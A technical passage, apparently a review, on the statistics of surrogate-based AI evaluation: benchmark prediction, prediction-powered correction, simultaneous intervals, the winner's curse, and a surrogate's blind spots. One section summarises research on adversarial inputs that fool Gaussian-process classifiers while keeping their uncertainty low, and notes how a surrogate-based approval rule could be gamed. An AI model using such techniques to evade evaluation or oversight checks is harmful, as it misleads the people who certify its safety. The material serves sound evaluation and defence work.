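Durand and colleagues required at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, so the estimated failure probability was 58 times the limit. They had stopped the search early to illustrate what an applicant could do next. One option was to switch on the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the requirement. The 33 iterations provided only 99 runs, so this conclusion depends almost entirely on the surrogate. Showing it directly at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 random runs without a failure.

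The requirement is also per approach, whereas the surrogate estimates the failure probability for one image at a random distance. An aircraft passes through the whole range of distances on every approach. A detector that always failed between 1.9 and 2.0 nautical miles would miss the runway in only about 2% of images under the assumed distance distribution, but it would miss it at some point on every approach. Other parts of the landing system might tolerate a brief miss, and the design of Durand and colleagues does track the runway from image to image, but the calculation would have to include this.

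Both papers describe the method as a supplement to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, and neither reports an approval. A later FAA technical report by Paul, Prince and colleagues uses an AI system for runway alignment to demonstrate a broader approach, which builds a safety case from structured arguments. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues also covers failure probability estimation.

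### Fog, darkness and other settings outside the surrogate

Moss and colleagues name weather, time of day, roll angle and the choice of runway as settings that future work could add. Their surrogate's only inputs are glide slope and distance. Suppose all the runs took place in clear weather, and the detector succeeded at 3 degrees and 1 nautical mile. For an approach in fog at the same angle and distance, the surrogate predicts success with a standard deviation of zero, because both approaches have the same inputs.

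More runs in clear weather can't fix this. They move the boundary closer to its true position in clear weather and narrow the intervals, but the same narrower intervals also apply to fog. If 10% of real approaches are in fog and the detector fails in 20% of those, the overall failure probability is 2.5% instead of 0.58%.

An untested condition can also make a system safer. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studied TaxiNet, a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. From some positions it failed by day but not at night, the opposite of what a tester would predict by assuming that darkness only makes vision harder. It did better at night from these positions because the lights along the centre line helped it locate the aircraft.

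The direct solution is to vary the setting. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) gives a GP weather settings as inputs and predicts where a vehicle's perception system meets a required F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections. The surrogate can then predict different scores for fog and sun, but the decision again uses only the GP's mean. A predicted score three points (0.03) above the requirement counts as a pass, although the GP's noise parameter is 0.035. If that is a standard deviation, the margin is smaller than the noise in one measurement.

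Adding settings makes the failure probability harder to estimate. A grid with 500 values per setting has 250,000 points for two settings but 125 million for three, so random sampling soon has to replace the final sum over the grid. More importantly, the failure boundary has more dimensions, so the surrogate needs more runs to locate it.

### A fixed system prompt or set of tools

In an AI evaluation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message) often has the same role as the weather in the runway example. Suppose an evaluator tests 60 of the 480 configurations with one system prompt and gets a posterior standard deviation of 3 points at some untested configuration. If a company then deploys the model with its own system prompt, the surrogate's 95% interval at that configuration is still ±5.9 points, even though the surrogate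 was fitted only to results from the evaluator's prompt.

The evaluator can use earlier evaluations to widen the interval. Suppose they show that system prompts shift the score up or down with a standard deviation of 6 points. The tested prompt and the company's prompt each have their own shift, so if the shifts are independent, their difference has a variance of 6² + 6² = 72 squared points. Adding the surrogate's 3² = 9 gives 81, so the standard deviation is 9 points and the interval is ±17.6, three times as wide. This assumes that a system prompt shifts all scores equally. If it affects some models or tasks more than others, the evaluator has to add another term to the calculation.

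As with new models, the precision of that 6-point figure depends on how many system prompts the evaluator has tried. If the shifts are normally distributed, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 70 times the lower end with two prompts, and about 5 times with five. Spreading a limited budget over several system prompts is therefore better than running every configuration under one.

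Tool access can change which failures are possible. A model that can't send emails can't email a private document to the wrong person, so an evaluation without an email tool records no such failures at any temperature or context length. A surrogate fitted to those runs would predict a failure rate of zero with a narrow interval. Widening the interval by a typical shift from other evaluations helps little, because the new tool introduces a kind of failure that the earlier scores did not measure. The evaluator has to run the model with the tool, for example in a simulated mailbox, to get data on that failure for the surrogate to use.

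## Benchmark prediction: models stronger than those on record

An evaluator can treat the model under test as one axis of the grid and order the models along it by accuracy. A new model stronger than all the earlier ones then lies beyond the end of the axis, just as 128,000 tokens lay beyond the tested context lengths in the worked example. Benchmark prediction estimates a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions and the full results already on record for other models, called source models.

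Most of the methods use linear regression, nearest neighbours, matrix completion, or item response theory (which gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty) rather than GPs. Many return a single number with no standard deviation, so their failures can't show whether a GP's error bars are too narrow. But they all predict a new model's scores from those of similar models, as ProEval does with its selected source models, and a model stronger than any on record may not resemble any earlier model.

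The closest relative of a GP here is kernel ridge regression, which Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used to improve several existing methods. Apart from the treatment of the mean, its formula is the GP posterior mean with a single noise variance λ:

prediction = cᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

Each input is a model's list of scores on the selected questions, and each output is its average score on the full benchmark.

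A GP would add an interval, but the interval would depend on the same source models. Suppose the source models' accuracies average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a new model answers 45 of 50 random questions correctly. The noise variance at 90% is 18 squared points, so the GP gives the new result a weight of 25/(25 + 18) = 0.58. It predicts 77.4%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 84%. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, the plain average is right, and the GP's prediction is almost four posterior standard deviations too low.

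### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the interpolation test, a random 75% of the models were source models, and the methods predicted the scores of the rest. In the extrapolation test, the source models were the least accurate half and the new models were the most accurate 30%. Each method could use 50 of a new model's answers. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, for six of the methods in both tests and in an extrapolation test with 200 answers.

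| Method | Interpolation, 50 answers | Extrapolation, 50 answers | Extrapolation, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Predictions corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

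The regression baseline draws 50 random questions and uses the source models to learn how scores on those questions relate to the full score. In interpolation, it beat most of the more elaborate methods, including several that choose their questions carefully. In extrapolation, its error was about three times that of averaging the scores on those 50 questions.

Increasing the number of answers from 50 to 200 cut the error of the plain average by more than half, but the regression's error only fell from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Most of the regression's error is therefore bias, not sampling noise. One likely cause is questions that every source model failed. These have no influence on the prediction, as with ProEval's score features, here because the penalty in ridge regression sets their weight to zero. Suppose every source model failed the same 15% of the questions, and a new model answers these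 correctly and matches the best source model on the other 85%. The regression then predicts the same score for both models, however many questions are sampled, although their true scores differ by 15 points.

The polynomial kernel of Bowyer and colleagues has the same limitation. It compares two models by multiplying their scores on each question and adding up the products, so a question that every source model failed always contributes zero.

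In an experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, Zhang and colleagues used only source models with an accuracy below 80%. The regression still beat the plain average for new models similar to those sources, but its predictions became much worse for new models above 80%.

Accuracy is only one way in which models differ, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how often two models succeed and fail on the same questions:

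similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their failures were independent. For two models that are each 80% accurate, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a similarity of 0.5. Prediction errors tended to be larger for new models that were less similar to the source models, under almost every method except the plain average. For the regression baseline, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This correlation is modest, so similarity would be a rough guide to the error for any one model.

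In extrapolation, the plain average beats every other method when it gets twice as many answers, so doubling the sample is a better use of money than any of the predictors. The paper also states that this holds in interpolation, but the averages it reports don't support that. With 100 answers, the plain average had an interpolation error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the regression with 50.

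### Predicting a scorecard from other benchmarks

BenchPress, a method from Microsoft, predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the table. BenchPress fills in the rest by matrix completion. It gives each model and each benchmark an offset and two further numbers, and predicts the score, on a logit scale for percentages, as

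overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. On scores hidden at random, the median absolute error was 4.6 points.

A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress had one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, the calculation counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its median error, listed in the paper as 0.5 points, is the smallest of its 11 real errors. For the three models with more than 60 scores, where the zeros matter less, the median errors with ten revealed scores were between 4.2 and 5.7 points. The predictions are still useful, but they improve much less with extra scores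 than the overall medians show.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then studied when the predictions can be trusted. Errors rose when they removed models whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's, and when they predicted the newest models from the oldest third instead of the middle third. Models with higher scores were easier to predict, but the table still contained other models that were just as strong, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say BenchPress can't reliably predict a model that has no close neighbour in the table.

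They also used disagreement between predictors as a warning. For each missing score, they measured the spread of predictions from 12 other methods and two variants of BenchPress. A small neural network then estimated the likely error from this spread and from features such as the number of known scores and the most similar model. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points.

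Disagreement between predictors is a useful signal only if they fail in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' extrapolation test, regression and principal component analysis both missed by more than 13 points on average. If both predictions were too low, they could have agreed closely and still been wrong. The same can happen to SPARC's three GPs far from the data.

BenchPress also uses conformal prediction to produce intervals. The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, or roughly ±13.5 points, so some errors are much larger than the median, which is below 5 points. In a check on 23 benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained 80% of the hidden scores. Those scores were chosen at random, so the result supports the intervals for models like those in the table. For the 27 newly released models, the paper reports prediction errors but not how often the intervals contained the actual scores.

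### Models that answered different questions

The regressions need every source model to have answered the same questions, but public records are rarely that complete. In Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of model pairs share no benchmark. An earlier method, from *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026), compared models by the text of their answers, but only on questions that both had answered.

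Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, removed this restriction with a product of two kernels, one for questions and one for answers. The affinity of two models is an average over every pair of their answers:

affinity = Σ k(questions) × k(answers) / Σ k(questions)

Answers to similar questions therefore count most. The method converts the affinities into distances, places the models in an eight-dimensional space, and predicts a new model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest neighbours.

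With one answer per task on 18 tasks, the prediction had an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the new model's own score on that one question. With eight answers per task, the new model's own average had the lower error, at 9.2 points against 10.9 for the prediction. A weighted combination of the two had the lowest error in both cases, at 12.6 and 7.3 points. The test excluded every model from the new model's developer, so closely related models could not make prediction easy.

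It did not exclude equally strong models from other developers. The nearest-neighbour average of five scores can't be higher than the highest of them, so it can never predict that a new model will set a record. If the best model on record scored 70% and the new one would score 85%, the prediction is at least 15 points too low. Combining the average with the new model's own answers reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The average also has no interval, which might have shown the evaluator that the prediction was uncertain.

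### Correcting the predictions with a random sample

An evaluator can correct a biased surrogate by running the new model on some randomly chosen questions. The corrected estimate is the surrogate's average prediction over all N questions plus its average error on a random sample of n:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pⱼ is the prediction for question j, and yᵢ is the new model's actual score on question i of the sample. Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

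Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the surrogate predicts that the new model will pass 80% of them and fail the rest. The evaluator runs the model on 50 random questions. On four of them, the model fails where the surrogate predicted a pass, an error of −1 each. On one, it passes where the surrogate predicted a failure, an error of +1. The other 45 predictions are correct. The mean error is (−4 + 1)/50 = −0.06, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

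The average of the 1,000 predictions is a known number, so only the mean error is uncertain. The squared errors add up to 5, which gives a sample variance of

S² = (5 − 50 × 0.06²)/49 = 0.098

For a random sample without replacement, the standard error is

√((1 − n/N) × S²/n) = √(0.95 × 0.098/50) = 0.043

The 95% interval is 0.74 ± 0.085, or about 66% to 82%. It includes the surrogate's original 80%, so these 50 questions are not enough to show that the surrogate was biased. A plain average of the 50 answers would have a standard error of about 0.061, and the evaluator would need about 93 answers for a plain average to be as precise as the corrected estimate.

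The correction works for any surrogate because the predictions cancel. Every question is equally likely to be sampled, so the expected mean error in the sample equals the mean error over all 1,000 questions. That mean error is the true average minus the average prediction, so adding the average prediction leaves the true average. If the surrogate predicted failure on every question, the formula would reduce to the plain average of the 50 answers.

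The quality of the surrogate affects only the width of the interval, which is narrower when the prediction errors vary less. Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than the plain average. The evaluator can prevent this by multiplying the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The cancellation also requires a surrogate that was not fitted to the 50 sampled answers. Otherwise its errors will usually be smaller on the sample than on the rest of the benchmark. The evaluator can avoid this by fitting the surrogate to one part of the sample and measuring its errors on another.

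An unbiased estimate can still have confidence intervals with poor coverage when the sample is small. If a surrogate is wrong on 2% of the questions, a sample of 50 contains no errors about 36% of the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero. Even without a surrogate, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) found that standard 95% intervals from 50 questions covered the true value only 88.7% of the time. A bootstrap method, which resamples the data and adjusts for bias and skew, reached 94.3%.

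In the extrapolation test of Zhang and colleagues, a version of this estimator was the only method that beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It reduced the error only from 4.6 points to 4.0, and the gain almost disappeared with 200 answers. The correction removes the bias of a surrogate trained on weaker models, but it can't make the surrogate's predictions informative.

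### What the random sample covers

A random sample of questions supports conclusions only about the bank it was drawn from. An evaluator who draws 50 questions from a bank of school mathematics can estimate the new model's average score on that bank, under the system prompt, temperature and tools used in those runs. The estimate and its interval do not apply to legal questions or to a different system prompt. If the longest document in the bank has 64,000 tokens, no random sample from it can correct the surrogate's prediction at 256,000 tokens.

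The correction also applies only to the average over the whole bank. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the surrogate's mean error is zero on the easy ones and −0.12 on the hard ones. The overall correction of −0.06 is right for the bank, but it leaves the estimate 6 points too high for the hard questions and 6 points too low for the easy ones.

Comparisons are even less reliable. Mozer shows that a single pooled correction cancels out when an analyst subtracts one group's estimate from another's. If the surrogate's mean error is −0.02 for one prompt and −0.10 for another, the estimated difference between the prompts is still wrong by 0.08 after the pooled correction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this error. The evaluator needs a separate random sample and correction for each prompt.

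### Guarantees and savings on 2,200 later models

An evaluator can give questions different chances of selection, as long as the weights compensate for the difference. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a surrogate to choose questions for the stronger 70-billion-parameter version. Questions with a high expected loss under the surrogate were more likely to be selected. Across their main experiments, which also used the 70-billion version as a surrogate, the error in the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than with uniform random sampling. Their 95% intervals for the size of that error contained the true value only 88% of the time. They obtained the intervals by resampling the weighted losses as if these were independent, which they are not.

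Wu and colleagues also draw questions with unequal probabilities. They tested their method on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, learning from the older half by release date and evaluating the newer half. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 questions, the method needed 1,500 answers to produce an interval as narrow as uniform sampling produced with 7,515. Across all budgets on two sets of benchmarks, it needed between four and five times fewer answers than uniform sampling. It needed between 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer than the best alternative that also had valid intervals.

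Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets (2.5% of the questions, or about 240 to 300 answers). It showed no trend with a model's release date or accuracy, as expected of an interval that doesn't rely on new models resembling old ones. The size of the savings does depend on that resemblance. When Wu and colleagues had no past results for a benchmark and used what they had learned from another, the method saved at most a factor of 1.32.

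The interval's guarantee holds only in the limit of many answers. A simple bound that holds for every sample size would be too wide to be useful here. Wu and colleagues calculate that it gives an interval of ±157 percentage points for 1,200 answers.

This method makes its predictions with a factor model similar to the one in BenchPress, but working on single questions. Wu and colleagues suggest GPs as one possible replacement. The GP's posterior variance could then help decide which questions to ask, while the errors on the questions asked would determine the width of the final interval.

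## Configurations chosen by an adversary

Correcting a benchmark prediction with real answers works because the evaluator draws the questions at random. An attacker instead tries many prompts and settings and keeps whichever makes the model misbehave most. Good average coverage gives little protection against this, because the attacker's choice depends on the true failure rates, including those the surrogate got wrong. An evaluator who reports the best of many results makes a similar selection without meaning any harm.

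### Thirty-six intervals at once

Suppose a surrogate gives 95% intervals for the failure rate at 36 configurations, and each interval independently has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. The chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. So even though the surrogate is perfectly calibrated, an attacker who can run the model at all 36 configurations will usually find one whose true failure rate lies outside its interval.

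Simultaneous intervals are wide enough to have a 95% probability of containing all 36 rates. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, allows each interval a miss probability of 0.05/36, or about 1 in 720. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction works even when the errors are correlated. For normal errors, the multiplier on the standard deviation rises from 1.96 to about 3.2. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval widens from ±5.9 to ±9.6 points.

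The multiplier grows slowly with the number of configurations, to 3.9 for 480 and 5.5 for a million. An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on each failure rate can use 3.0 for the 36 configurations. A GP also gives the correlations between its errors, so the evaluator can simulate the largest standardised error among the 36 and use its 95th percentile as the multiplier. This is somewhat lower than 3.2 when errors at neighbouring configurations are correlated.

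The correction only helps if the kernel and the normal tails are right. If every stated standard deviation is half the correct value, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 36 corrected intervals misses the true rate. Heavy tails are harder to notice. If the standard deviations are correct but the errors follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, ordinary 95% intervals cover 94.7% of the true rates, which no practical check could distinguish from 95%. But the chance that at least one corrected interval misses is 28% instead of 5%. Forty held-out runs provide almost no information about misses that should happen once in 720 configurations, and conformal calibration at that level would need at least 719 calibration runs.

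### Bounds that hold at every point

The Bonferroni correction needs a finite list of configurations, but temperature is continuous and there is no limit to the prompts an attacker could write. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, prove bounds that hold at all inputs at once. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B r(x) + e(x) for every x

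Here B is an upper bound on the norm of the true function, the same measure of roughness as in the results of Karvonen and colleagues. The factor r(x) is the posterior standard deviation without the part due to noise, and e(x) bounds the effect of noise on the prediction. To cover infinitely many inputs, Teutsch and colleagues lay a fine mesh over the input space, apply a Bonferroni-like correction to the mesh points, and use the kernel's continuity to bound the variation between them.

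The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. One version of the bound requires only that the noise has known limits, which suits scores between 0% and 100%. Another allows correlated noise, which occurs when all configurations use the same questions.

The difficulty is B, which the evaluator has to know in advance. In the worked example on context length, which had a prior mean of 88%, r(x) is about 3.0 points at 128,000 tokens, and for normal noise and δ = 0.05 the noise term adds about 1.4 points. The bound then depends almost entirely on B:

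| Assumed limit B | Bound on the error at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±4 points |
| 3 | ±10 points |
| 9.3 | ±29 points |

The curve fitted to the three runs has a norm of 1.0, so a limit close to 1 is consistent with the data. But a function with norm B always stays within B times the signal standard deviation of the prior mean. With a signal standard deviation of 3 points, a fall from 88% to 60% requires a norm of at least 28/3, or 9.3. An evaluator who wants the bound to allow for such a fall has to assume beforehand that it is possible.

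This problem is well known in safe Bayesian optimisation, where a search may try only settings that a bound marks as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds it unclear how to derive B in practice, because known numerical methods generally give lower limits on the norm, and safety requires an upper limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes experiments in which an invalid B led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice if they depend on B.

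*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes limiting the function's slope instead. A slope is at least easier to discuss, since an evaluator can ask whether accuracy could fall by more than 25 points when the context length doubles. Claude lost 31 points between 64K and 128K tokens in LOCA-bench, so such a drop is possible. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that estimating the steepest slope is about as hard as estimating the norm, and instead tries to overestimate the norm from data.

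More data can't fully replace an assumption about how smooth the function is. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* explains that bands valid at every point can't adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness, so bands that allow for rough functions stay wide even when the true function is smooth. The problem comes from functions that are close to a smooth function on average but far from it at some point. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) shows that bands can adapt if one rules out the rough functions too close to the smooth ones, which is again an assumption.

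A model with a rare failure is one such function. Suppose it always misbehaves on 1,000 prompts in a pool of a million and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, and 60 random runs have a 94% chance of finding no failures. A surrogate that predicts zero everywhere is wrong by 0.1 percentage points on average, but by 100 on the prompts an attacker is looking for.

### Uncertainty as a defence for classifiers

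An evaluator might hope that the surrogate at least becomes uncertain at the configurations an attacker picks. Security researchers tested whether GP classifiers, the kind of model ProEval's developers tried for pass-fail scores, become uncertain on adversarial inputs. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier assigns them to the wrong class.

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) expected adversarial inputs to lie further from the training data than ordinary ones. A GP with a stationary kernel should then have higher variance at the adversarial inputs. They measured the range that contained 95% of the variances for ordinary test inputs and rejected any input whose variance fell outside it. They did the same with the GP's mean.

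Most of the altered inputs came from attacks on other classifiers, such as neural networks, but some targeted the GP directly. The thresholds worked well on spam emails, except against one family of attacks. Results were mixed for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 9s, and poor both for distinguishing 3s from 8s and for malware. On the malware data, however, the classifier still labelled most of the altered files correctly, so there were fewer errors to detect. Grosse and colleagues concluded that even unoptimised thresholds reject adversarial inputs in many scenarios, and they left the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for later work.

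In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied such attackers by searching for the smallest change to an input that would make a GP classifier choose the wrong class with confidence above 0.95, while leaving it no more uncertain than it was about the original. The classifier got all of the resulting inputs wrong, on spam and on four image tasks. Its confidence was often about 0.948, just below the target.

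Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence barely increased how much the attacker had to alter the inputs. On 3s and 8s, the average size of the alteration rose from 0.029 to 0.030. Many of the same inputs also misled Bayesian neural networks, often with high confidence and low uncertainty, although the search had used only the GP. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which model provides the uncertainty estimate.

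The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 2017 attacks were designed only to produce a wrong class, and high variance was a side effect. In the 2018 search, low variance was a goal. The 2017 study also found an exception consistent with the 2018 result, in that inputs optimised to stay close to the original in Euclidean distance remained hard to detect. The squared exponential kernel uses the same distance, so an input that has moved only a short way is still near the training data, and its variance stays low.

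Later work supports the 2018 result. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found that Bayesian neural networks are highly susceptible to adversarial inputs, even when their uncertainty is used to detect those inputs, and identified errors in earlier studies that had claimed otherwise. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extended such attacks from classification to regression, the task a surrogate performs, and showed that an attacker can manipulate a model's uncertainty estimate as well as its prediction.

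*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute, to any chosen precision, the lowest and highest probability that a GP classifier gives anywhere in a region around an input. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) calculates the minimum number of features an attacker must change, starting from any input, to switch the classifier from confidence in one class to confidence in the other. For small images of 3s and 5s, an attacker had to change at least three pixels to do this to a GP with a suitable length-scale, compared with a guaranteed minimum of two for logistic regression.

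### What carries over to a surrogate

These guarantees limit how far the GP's output can move, which is useful for a classifier because a slightly altered 3 is still a 3 and should be classified the same way. For a surrogate, however, a small change to a prompt can change the AI model's true failure rate, and a prediction that barely moves will miss that change. The guarantee of Smith and colleagues would hold even for a surrogate that predicted 5% everywhere, regardless of the model's true failure rate.

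The attacker's aim also usually differs from that in the classifier studies, where the GP was the target. In an evaluation, attackers target the AI model and may not know that a surrogate exists. They search the model for high failure rates, so they tend to find configurations where the surrogate's prediction was too low, but they have no reason to prefer those with a small standard deviation. Some of the configurations they find may lie in regions where the standard deviation was large, which gives the evaluator a reason to test those regions first.

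The 2018 result applies more directly when someone benefits from misleading the surrogate. Suppose a regulator approves, without running it, any system prompt whose predicted failure rate plus two standard deviations is below 5%. This rule favors low uncertainty, as the 2018 search did. A developer who tries a thousand prompts against it will find some that pass because the surrogate is wrong about them.

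How easily an adversary can exploit the surrogate depends on the inputs. A temperature of 0.5 is close to 0.4 and 0.6, and with only a few numeric settings an adversary has few places to hide an error. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and two instructions that differ by a single "not" can have nearby embeddings but produce opposite behaviour. After runs on the first instruction, the surrogate would give its prediction for the second a small standard deviation. A regulator can remove most of the incentive to exploit this by running the submitted prompt itself on questions the developer hasn't seen.

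### Reporting the best of many configurations

Selection also biases measured scores, with no surrogate and no attacker involved. If an evaluator tests many prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score, that score is probably high partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For H configurations with the same true score and independent normal errors, the highest measured score exceeds the true one by roughly

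σ √(2 ln H) / √M

where M is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the result on one question. This slightly overstates the bias, but it shows that the bias grows slowly with the number of configurations and shrinks as the evaluator adds questions.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect with 500 questions and prompts whose true scores were all about 59.6%. The best measured score was on average 1.5 points too high with three prompts and 4.0 points too high with 50. Between two equally good systems, one with 50 prompts and one with three, the one with 50 had the higher reported score 94% of the time.

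In a related simulation, the coverage of an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score fell from 95.7% to 49.3% as the number of candidates rose from one to 50. With 50 candidates, every interval that missed the true score was entirely above it. The stated standard error was 1.58 times as large as the real variation in the winning score, so the interval was wide enough but centred too high.

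A simple correction is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. With 1,000 questions, an evaluator can pick the best of 50 prompts on the first 500 and report its score on the rest. Luck on the first 500 doesn't carry over to the other 500, so the reported score is unbiased for that prompt, but it uses only half of the questions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose a more elaborate version called SIREN. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and splits a set of questions not used in the search into two parts. It uses scores on one part to weight the candidates and scores on the other to calculate their weighted average. SIREN repeats this over several splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results. To get an interval, it randomly reweights the questions many times, accounting for the effect on both the candidates' weights and the final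 scores. The same calculation gives simultaneous intervals for several systems and search budgets. In the simulation with 50 candidates, SIREN's intervals contained the true value 94.4% of the time.

The choice of weights determines how close the weighted score is to the best candidate's score. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), with the score between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 40% and nine others score 30%, the best prompt gets a weight of only 10.9%, and the weighted score is 31.1%, close to the shortlist's plain average of 31%. That would be misleading for a company that deploys the best prompt, or for an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker's best prompt achieves. A sharper weighting reduces the problem but makes the interval less reliable when two candidates are nearly tied.

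This also explains much of the gap in the paper's real experiments, which tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the winner's score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above SIREN's reference. But when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high, and SIREN's average error was 0.24 points. We would expect a small bias, because the shortlists held at most ten candidates and the tests used more than 1,000 questions. The winner's curse matters more when evaluators compare dozens of similar configurations on a few hundred questions.

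A GP surrogate can reduce this bias by itself, because it pulls lucky results towards the prior mean and the scores of neighbouring configurations. If the true scores were draws from the prior, the posterior distribution at the winning configuration would be correct even after the selection, because it is already conditioned on every score used in the selection. For 50 prompts with identical true scores, a well-fitted surrogate would attribute nearly all the variation to noise and predict about the same score for each. If its signal variance were too large, it would instead attribute the winner's lucky score to a real difference between prompts.

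### A jump between neighbouring values

A surrogate is most likely to fail in a search for the worst configuration when the true rate changes abruptly. On a grid of 36 configurations, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that attacks succeeded at most 28% of the time for five of the six values of one setting, but between 49% and 81% of the time at the sixth.

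Suppose a setting has six equally spaced values, with a failure rate of 10% at the first five and 65% at the sixth. If an evaluator runs only the first five, the surrogate, with its smooth kernel, misses the jump just as it missed the drop in accuracy at long context lengths. The simultaneous correction is far too small to help.

Running the sixth value reveals the jump but doesn't correct the predictions around it. Suppose the surrogate uses a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of one step, a prior mean of 10%, a signal standard deviation of 20 points and a noise standard deviation of 3. If the setting can also take intermediate values, the surrogate predicts 37% halfway between the fifth and sixth, with a 95% interval from 30% to 44%. If the rate switches abruptly, the true rate there is either 10% or 65%, and both are more than seven standard deviations from the prediction,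 even though interpolating between two runs is usually the easiest kind of off-grid prediction. The predicted curve also ripples where the true rate is flat, falling to 4% halfway between the fourth and fifth values, where the true rate is 10%.

The ripple and the false confidence both come from the kernel's preference for smooth functions. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the preference by breaking a function into components, from slow waves to fast ones. The squared norm is the sum

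Σ wⱼ² / λⱼ

where wⱼ is the size of component j in the function and λⱼ is the weight the kernel gives to that component. A smooth kernel gives fast components a tiny λⱼ, so even a small amount of them makes the norm large, and a sharp jump needs many fast components.

In the invented example, the smoothest curve through the first five rates is flat and has a norm of zero. Requiring the curve to also pass through 65% at the sixth value raises the smallest possible norm to 3.9 with a length-scale of one step, 19 with two steps and 91 with three. A curve with a discontinuity in a continuous setting has no finite norm under this kernel, so no value of B makes the uniform bound valid.

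A rougher kernel gives more realistic intervals near the jump. With the Matérn 1/2 kernel from the runway study and the same parameters, the surrogate predicts 34% halfway between the fifth and sixth values, with an interval from 7% to 61%. That interval includes 10% and nearly reaches 65%. But the posterior variance doesn't depend on the scores, so the interval is also about ±27 points between the fourth and fifth values, where there is no jump.

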